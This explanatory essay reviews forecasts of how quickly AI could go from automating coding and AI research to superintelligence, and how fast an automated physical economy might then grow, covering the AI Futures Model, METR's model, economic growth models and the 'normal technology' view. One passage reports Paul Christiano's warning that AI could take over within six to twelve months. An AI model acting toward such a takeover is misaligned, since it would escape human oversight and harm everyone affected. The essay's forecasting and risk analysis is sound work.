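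Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have since compared their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, at which a one-year takeoff would last 16 months. But most of the measurements cover the years before AI does much of the research, so they don't test the large speed-ups that make the takeoff short.

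### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group replaced its method with the AI Futures Model, which simulates progress continuously and lets the company keep adding computing power. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI acquires the research judgement of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually the limits of intelligence.

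The group calls research judgement *taste*, which covers setting the direction of research, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Lifland expects taste to matter more than coding in a very fast takeoff. He recalls that in the model, unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times as fast, since experiments still need computing power. Better taste doesn't run into this limit as quickly, because it makes every experiment more valuable.

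As with r, better taste can keep progress accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that making software ten times as efficient also improves AI's taste enough to make each experiment four times as valuable. If the next tenfold improvement requires three times as much cumulative research, progress speeds up. If it requires six times as much, progress slows down unless the company gets more chips.

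The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AIs have moved through the human range on other measures of ability. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone is not enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, and each takes 20% longer. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes two months, research becomes 32 times as fast after about 15 months in the new model and after less than six in AI 2027.

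The uncertainty is large. In 38% of the new model's simulations, the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. New chips and better coding also speed up progress, so the takeoff is faster than it would be from better research taste alone.

The table shows the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and within three years, first in the model with Lifland's settings and then in his own forecast.

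| | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's settings | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own forecast | 30% | 60% |

The model's median is therefore more than three years, while Lifland's own is probably around two. He forecasts a faster takeoff than the model mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Unknown errors in the model could mean a slower takeoff, but he thinks the other two considerations outweigh this.

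Kokotajlo also shifted the model's results towards a faster takeoff. At the time, his median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year after his median for fully automated coding. For Lifland, the gap was about two and a half years. These gaps only roughly indicate how long either man expected the interval to last. AI at the level of top experts would still fall short of the model's definition of superintelligence.

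They also disagree about whether a later start would mean a slower takeoff. In the model, it usually does, because the same settings that make AI automate coding early also make it improve quickly afterwards. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if coding takes a long time to automate, companies will have far more computing power by then, and AI might use it to advance extremely quickly.

### Three updates in 2026

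The first update moved the takeoff earlier but didn't change its length much. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Their medians for AI at the level of top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

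*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways of predicting when AI would automate coding. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The same update also added the delay from training each new AI to the model. This change was less prominent but matters more for the length of the takeoff. It made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

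The AI Futures Project also describes how Brendan Halstead corrected the model's results by hand. The model doesn't account for the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production, so he limited the time from automated coding to AI at the level of top experts. The limit was two years in a quarter of the simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, and the rest had no limit. At least half of his simulated takeoffs therefore last no more than five years. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. Both corrections are reasonable, but the numbers are judgement calls.

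Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, soon after METR's report on Anthropic. They take the report to mean that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This broader system could hardly arrive before the superhuman researcher. So if the researcher arrives by the end of 2027, their forecasts imply at least a 35% to 65% chance that the broader system will too. If both arrive by then, they would most likely be less than a year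 apart.

Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation gave late 2027, and extending the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028. None of these extrapolations includes any further speedup in progress from automation.

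They also used the full model, discarding every simulation in which AI was not making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date among the remaining simulations was February 2027. It moved later when they also required AI to have been making progress 1.2 times as fast in May.

Discarding simulations this way works well if the model is right and events are following one of its less likely paths. But an observation with less than a 4% probability under the model also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case the surviving simulations could be misleading too. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and came to no strong conclusions.

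The evidence has also changed direction quickly. In August, the group judged that AI's contribution to research was further behind the AI 2027 scenario than the other things it measured. In November, it judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of the reversal probably came from better information about one company, though AI also improved in between.

### Does faster AI research lead straight to superintelligence?

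The November forecast assumes that AI which is superhuman at AI research will soon become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report provides no evidence for this. METR studied how quickly Anthropic was automating AI research. People who expect a long transition often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but they doubt that superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow, because that may depend on things outside the company, such as collecting data about other kinds of work.

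This is a strong objection to using METR's report to estimate the length of the transition. The AI Futures Project itself describes its model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. If the conversion is wrong, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 with superintelligence still many years away.

The starting date is also in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's time horizon with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's measurements gives a time horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon in the AI 2027 scenario is more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

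Since time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, a 33-fold error amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months. Correcting it would delay the forecast start of the takeoff by that long, but wouldn't necessarily make the takeoff longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

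### What if there is no explosion?

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model with deliberately conservative assumptions. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing just one of them could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has only eight parameters. Its main equation is:

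dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power matter. As in Jones's equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, everyone works on the remaining 10%, which has the same effect as employing ten times as many people. When AI can do 99%, the effect is the same as employing a hundred times as many.

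The share f rises with effective compute and approaches 100% without reaching it. In the middle of Kwa's range of assumptions, raising f from 50% to 99% takes roughly a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase would take about five years.

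Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks. In the median simulation, AI passes 99% in 2032, six and a half to seven years later.

AI labour speeds up research only modestly in this model. With α in the middle of its range, multiplying the effective workforce by 100 makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times its 2026 level by 2035, mostly because computing power grows. In most simulations, software is at least 1,000 times as efficient by then.

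Kwa doesn't regard this as a forecast of takeoff, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will develop far better research taste than any person. It does show how much change existing trends could produce without an intelligence explosion. In the model, AI automates nearly all AI research within about seven years and becomes enormously more efficient, though it never completely replaces people. Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

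Some of the model's assumptions are less conservative. It assumes that companies will more than double their computing power each year until 2029, and that computing power can make up for a shortage of labour without limit. If companies largely stopped investing in chips, AI would take longer to automate research.

So far, automation may be slightly ahead of the model. In the model, AI must be able to do 60% of researchers' tasks to make them 2.5 times as fast. Kwa later estimated that coding agents had reached this point at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. With the middle values, the model reaches it around the start of 2027. But Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of AI, and the difference is well within the model's uncertainty.

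### What people say when asked

Expert opinion is already part of these models. The speed-ups in the AI 2027 forecast, for example, come partly from asking researchers how much slower their work would be with a tenth of the computing power for experiments, or how much better the best researcher's judgement is than the median researcher's. Such questions are useful because researchers have relevant experience, but nobody has experience of the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence.

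Four forecasters with FutureSearch directly estimated one part of the takeoff, the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Their combined median was 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3, and the top of their range was 2.1 years, compared with 0.95. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, they thought this step would probably take months, but they left more room for a delay. Four people are too few to show what experts in general believe.

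Answers to the larger 2023 survey of AI researchers changed greatly with the wording of the questions, and the AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. These are good reasons not to treat the median answer as a settled expert view, though specialists who have spent years on forecasts can share mistakes too.

METR's report on Anthropic also changed the views of several commentators. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Once it exists, he expects AI that can do all digital work to follow quickly. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

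Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano sees a possibility of AI taking over within six to 12 months. This is a striking change from 2018, when Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow enough to give people years of warning. But his warning isn't an estimate of how long the transition would take, because he is describing a possibility and a takeover could happen before AI reaches superintelligence in every field.

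### Comparing the durations

The forecasts are easier to compare when they estimate the time between similar milestones. Where a forecast gives only median dates, the table shows the time between those dates.

| Interval | Forecast | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Partial to full automation | Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About 3 years |
| Partial to nearly full automation | METR: 25–50% to 99% of AI research tasks | 6.5 to 7 years |
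| Automated coding to superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland: AI 2027 forecast | About 1 year |
| Automated coding to superintelligence | AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings | More than 3 years |
| Automated coding to superintelligence | Lifland's own forecast | About 2 years |
| Automated AI research to superintelligence | Kokotajlo and Lifland: AI 2027 forecast | About 9 months |
| All cognitive tasks to superhuman AI | Davidson | Less than 1 year |

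Some of the difference between one year and more than three comes from the starting points. AI 2027 measures from a superhuman coder, which is a higher bar than AI that can merely replace a company's coders, so its count starts later. When the AI Futures Project started both models at a superhuman coder, the newer one still had a longer median, but it gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the older model's median.

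Estimates outside the table range even more widely, from under a year in Cotra's naive extrapolation to more than a human lifetime in Davidson and Houlden's central run, which relies on software alone.

These forecasts are not independent, so it would be a mistake to average them as if they were. The same people produced the AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model, and the latter handles diminishing returns to research much as Davidson's model does. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model and took many of the parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking around. All three later models rely on a version of Jones's equation. If the equation doesn't hold when the research workforce grows a thousandfold in a year, they will all be wrong for the same reason.

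The forecasts also share much of their data. METR's time horizons set the original date for automated coding in the AI Futures Model, and METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November update and the basis of Cotra's extrapolation. An error in METR's estimate would therefore shift several forecasts at once, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of shared errors. If n forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, together they are worth:

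n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with unrelated errors are worth five. If the correlation is 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, the same five are worth only 1.2. Adding more forecasts of the same kind could never raise that above 1.25.

The methods used within a single forecast can share errors. In August, the time horizon, coding and revenue methods gave similar dates for automated coding, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people chose the values for all three methods, including how much revenue a company would earn when AI first automated coding. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

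A mistake in one shared assumption can shift forecasts by years. When the AI Futures Project replaced its old model of how soon AI would automate coding, the new median date was about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from correcting how much partly automated research speeds itself up. The old model had assumed that doubling research speed would permanently double progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

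Kokotajlo thinks that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about which values to put in the models. The two forecasts he worked on, published eight months apart, support this view. The newer one's median was longer mainly because the group had changed its method for estimating how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement.

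## How soon would the physical economy speed up?

Most forecasts of takeoff end when AI becomes superintelligent. The physical economy would probably take years longer to change, because companies can copy better software almost at once but need time to build power stations and chip factories. Published calculations suggest that once machines can do nearly all work, physical output could double in about four years, and eventually about once a year. Economists who expect some tasks to still require people project much slower growth, around 10% a year in 2040 even in a fast scenario.

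### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software. It could design better chips, taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. It could also use robots to make more chips, which includes mining raw materials and building factories.

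AI would probably take over software research first, then chip research, and chip production last. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research needs physical experiments, and specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person. Chip production needs advanced robots.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
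|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 |

The percentages are rough estimates for each loop on its own, excluding obstacles such as regulation and war. With all three loops running, the chance of acceleration rises to about 90%. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles how quickly they can build more. If the robots also improve robot design even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

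The last column shows how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Current kinds of chip could become about 100 times better. The full millionfold gain would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use. The 10^5 figure for chip production applies if people capture energy only on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would allow another factor of 10^9.

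Manufacturing delays would matter even if AI designed a much better chip overnight. Factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so making enough new chips to match the existing stock could take about a year.

Superintelligence could come before or after an industrial expansion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a rapid scenario in which software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. In their gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to accelerate progress, so significantly superhuman AI does not arrive until robots have built more factories.

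### Why automating 13% of tasks might be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these gains would spread through the economy. Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks in every industry, including research. AI workers then produce goods and help improve software, chips and every other technology. Better software and chips make AI workers cheaper, and a richer economy can afford more of them and more research.

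Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. If people reinvest what they get back, a return of $1.10 on each dollar becomes $1.21 in the next round and keeps growing, while a return of 90 cents falls to 81 cents and keeps shrinking.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their work, the four economists calculate that explosive growth requires AI to do only 13% of tasks, if it does the same share in every industry. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would double. They need only the share of income that goes to workers, the share of tasks that AI does, and how quickly research gets harder in each technology. For the last, they use Bloom and colleagues' estimates and a study of language-model algorithms.

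Automating chip research has a particularly large effect because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other research. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

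The 13% figure is so low mainly because the model uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 1. This means that doing more of the tasks AI performs can always make up for a shortage in the tasks people perform. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also say that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. The result is good evidence of strong feedback between industries, but not a reason to expect an explosion as soon as AI does 13% of the work.

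### Tasks that only people can do

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit output however cheap the others become. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

Suppose AI takes over the mental work that accounts for a third of GDP and makes it many times as productive, while everything else stays the same. The table shows that total output grows by very different amounts under the two assumptions.

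| Productivity of the automated third | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.75 | Output if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.14 times | 1.24 times | 1.26 times |
| 10 times | 1.19 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.19 times | 2.9 times | 10 times |
| Infinite | 1.19 times | 3.4 times | Infinite |

With σ at 0.3, even infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by only 19% (Jones and Tonetti give 18%). Doubling productivity in that third achieves most of this gain, because the other two-thirds soon limit output.

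The 19% figure is too low for a period of several years, because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Companies would also build more machines.

Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for such changes and lets automation spread, but growth still accelerates slowly. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

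The paper is a preliminary draft, and the numbers have already changed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites another version of it, in which growth in the fastest scenario is 13% in 2040. It forecasts at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. Jones and Tonetti's model also depends on a measurement they call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate what share of them machines did in each year.

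### Can automation outrun the drag?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how fast that would have to be. While the share of income going to the owners of capital stays constant, income per person grows at approximately:

growth = improvement in human productivity + x ÷ (1 − σ)

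Here x is the rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% more productive each year. With σ at 0.3, each percentage point of x adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth.

| Time for the share of tasks done by people to halve | Time for income per person to double |
|---|---|
| 41 years (American business since 1950) | 24 years |
| 17 years (the computer industry) | 11 years |
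| 5 years | 3.4 years |
| 17 months | 1 year |

Actual American growth has been slower than the first row implies because other factors reduced productivity. But the equation shows that weak links slow growth only while they remain. Even with a σ of 0.3, an economy's income would double every year if the number of tasks people still do halved every 17 months.

If some essential tasks can't be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, but that could take a long time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supposes that one task in 20 still needs people. Workers from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks people would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. This seems right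 for manufacturing, where a product doesn't depend on who made it, though the 20-fold growth would still require that the workers who moved could do the remaining jobs.

Jones and Tonetti agree that full automation would eventually make growth explode. The main disagreement is about when machines will take over the last tasks, many of which are physical.

### From human hands to robots

Before robots are ready, AI could raise physical output by directing human workers. *The industrial explosion* roughly estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and moving more people into manual work would double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold. The essay describes all three estimates as uncertain, and the threefold gain from better management looks especially hard to achieve quickly.

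After that, growth depends on how fast people and machines can build robots. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI software. The same essay estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency within a year, while robot technology takes one to four years.

Robots would be very profitable if AI could control them well. A humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car, so Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars in mass production. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that billions of people do physical work, so demand for such a robot would be nearly unlimited.

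Factories take longer than robots to pay off. In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Robots working day and night might cut the usual time to between three and six months. Chip factories now take years to build and contain some of the world's most complicated machines.

Electricity would probably be among the slowest things to expand, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of power. Binder simulates what would happen if AI able to do all human work arrived today. In the simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

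Growth starts slowly in this simulation because little of what today's economy makes adds to its productive capacity. People consume about four-fifths of output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investors would have to bid machinery and construction workers away from other uses. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

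The four years could easily be too short. Binder's simulation has a planner who directs investment across the whole economy, whereas real companies would have to guess which factories to build and would sometimes guess wrong. The simulation also starts with AI that is ready to do every job, and leaves firms little time to learn how to use it. But some of the investment could happen before AI reached that point, which would shorten the delay.

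### How fast could automated industry double?

Binder estimates the eventual doubling time from official US tables of what each industry buys from every other. These tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Companion tables show how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it produces. Applied to about 400 American industries, with free labour and today's working hours, his method gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate, or 1.1 years. The next table adds more realistic costs one at a time and gives the doubling times in months.

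| Costs included so far | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and materials, with free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months |

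How much a society consumes instead of reinvesting makes the largest difference, and this is a choice rather than a physical limit. Countries competing for power might reinvest nearly everything, while voters might prefer to spend the gains on houses and health care.

The cost of robots and computers has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy would grow, because they would make up a small part of what it produces. If they cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would still double in about two years at today's operating hours, before counting the other costs. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it.

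These estimates hold technology fixed, apart from the AI and robots needed to replace workers. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets companies redesign production using current or past methods. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments. An economy that doubles every year also has little use for machines that last 30 years, so it can build cheaper, shorter-lived ones. Some old methods become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery than a modern one, and robots would make that labor cheap. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

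Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. In a simple version of Binder's model, the growth rate g depends on how much new capital each unit of existing capital produces in a year, k, and on the delay in years before the new capital starts work, L:

g = k × e^(−gL)

The table shows the doubling times this gives when k is 0.79, and when better methods double it.

| Delay before new capital starts work | k = 0.79 | k = 1.58 |
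|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Making capital twice as productive halves the economy's doubling time if new capital can be used immediately, but shortens it by less than a third if construction takes two years. A superintelligence would therefore have to speed up construction as well as improve the machines.

Biology suggests that much faster growth is physically possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in about a day. But a fly's brain can't run other software, and nobody knows whether machines could make general-purpose chips that quickly.

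A doubling time of one to three years seems reasonable for a fully automated industrial base that has already reorganised itself, because the estimate holds under large changes in most of the costs. The assumption of full automation is much less certain. A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

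### Compared with growth today

According to Wood Mackenzie's *Artificial intelligence and the future of energy*, world output doubled over the past 25 years, which implies growth of about 2.8% a year. Jones reports that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, a rate at which output doubles every 35 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow as much in one year as the world economy did in the past 25.

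By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year. The table applies the test to each case as if the whole world followed the same path.

| Case | Path of output | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace of automation | Growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 | No takeoff by 2075 |
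| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve like computers | Growth of 9.6% in 2040, then an explosion before 2060 | Slow |
| Binder, full automation from the start | First doubling in about four years, the next in two | Slow |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, software research fully automated | Infinite output within six years | Probably fast |

The last result depends on the shape of the path. If output followed a simple hyperbolic curve, starting at today's growth rate and reaching infinity in six years, it would rise by only about 35% in the first five years. Nearly all the growth would come in the sixth year, and output would not double over any four-year period before then. Construction delays make such a path very unlikely, and the simulation leaves out bottlenecks.

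Binder's case only narrowly counts as slow, and it uses electricity as a stand-in for total output. He avoids converting physical output into GDP because prices would change too much. If goods became very cheap while human services stayed expensive, measured GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of machines.

A slow result in Binder's case would also give people less warning than Christiano had in mind. The four-year doubling begins only after AI can do all human work. If software improvements had already produced superintelligence by then, the years of rapid growth would come too late to warn people of it.

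## What could stretch the transition to decades?

The transition could last decades if spending on computing power stopped growing just as software became harder to improve, or if governments agreed to hold AI back. The best-known argument for a transition this long is that people take time to put new technology to use. But slow adoption could delay most of AI's effects on the world without delaying superintelligence itself.

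### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In their newsletter of the same name, they explain that "normal" means people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is trivial or predictable. The benefits and risks of such technologies arrive when people use them rather than when engineers invent them.

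On this view, a technology passes through four stages before it changes society, and a different factor slows each stage. The table follows the slides of a talk on Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Building products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
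| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Products tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Most of the support for this argument comes from economic history. The electric dynamo dates from the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, as DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. They needed new layouts, new skills and new ways of doing business. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains didn't appear until the late 1990s. Research by the historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, partly because the industries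 that used steam were at first a small share of the economy.

Narayanan's favourite modern example is radiology. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Narayanan suggests this is because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so a machine could do each task well and still not replace the person.

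Many people can have access to AI without using it much. In his talk, Narayanan cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. A survey of American doctors found that most used AI, but it counted the use of software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

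These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since. OpenAI also sharply increased the use of reasoning models by having GPT-5 switch to them automatically, so a product change can sometimes remove a barrier that looked like human habit. Air traffic control is a better example of a lasting barrier, because it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone involved can see the harm caused by the delay.

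### Slow to improve, or slow to matter?

Most of this evidence is about the effects of AI rather than its development. A hospital that takes 20 years to change how it works will benefit late from AI, but the hospital doesn't train the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. Someone could therefore accept all of their economic history and still expect superintelligence in 2028.

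For the speed of AI research, adoption by AI companies themselves matters more than adoption by other customers, and it has been quick. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Unlike most hospitals and law firms, the company builds the tool, employs its users and needs nobody's permission to change how they work.

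Three of their arguments do concern ability. One is that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which ties progress to the pace of real-world use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two systems to show when this matters. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person in history. The work that led to Waymo's driverless cars began about 20 years ago and has gone slowly because each stage had to pass painstaking trials on real roads. AI research falls between the two, because some of its results take minutes to check and others take months.

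Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much room above human performance in most fields. Chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, but they think few other tasks do. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They could be right about this without the transition taking much longer, because designing a better AI doesn't require predicting elections. Their doubt matters more to whether AI can reach superintelligence at all. They regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

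Their argument about self-improvement is the most relevant here and the least developed. They say that AI can't remove external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems by improving its own design. That is right about permits, power stations and the time a clinical trial takes. But a company can get far more out of its existing chips by improving its software. The limits on that process are inside AI research, and the evidence about them is mixed. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

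AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides in such exchanges mostly fail to address each other's arguments. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they don't think anyone can forecast that far ahead. This makes their expectation of decades hard to test. It is a judgement based on precedent, and they offer no model for using observations in 2026 to lengthen or shorten the estimate.

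### Two rejected papers

Since then, they have begun testing how well AI does research. In August 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described a method they call a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each one. The papers' authors then reviewed the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

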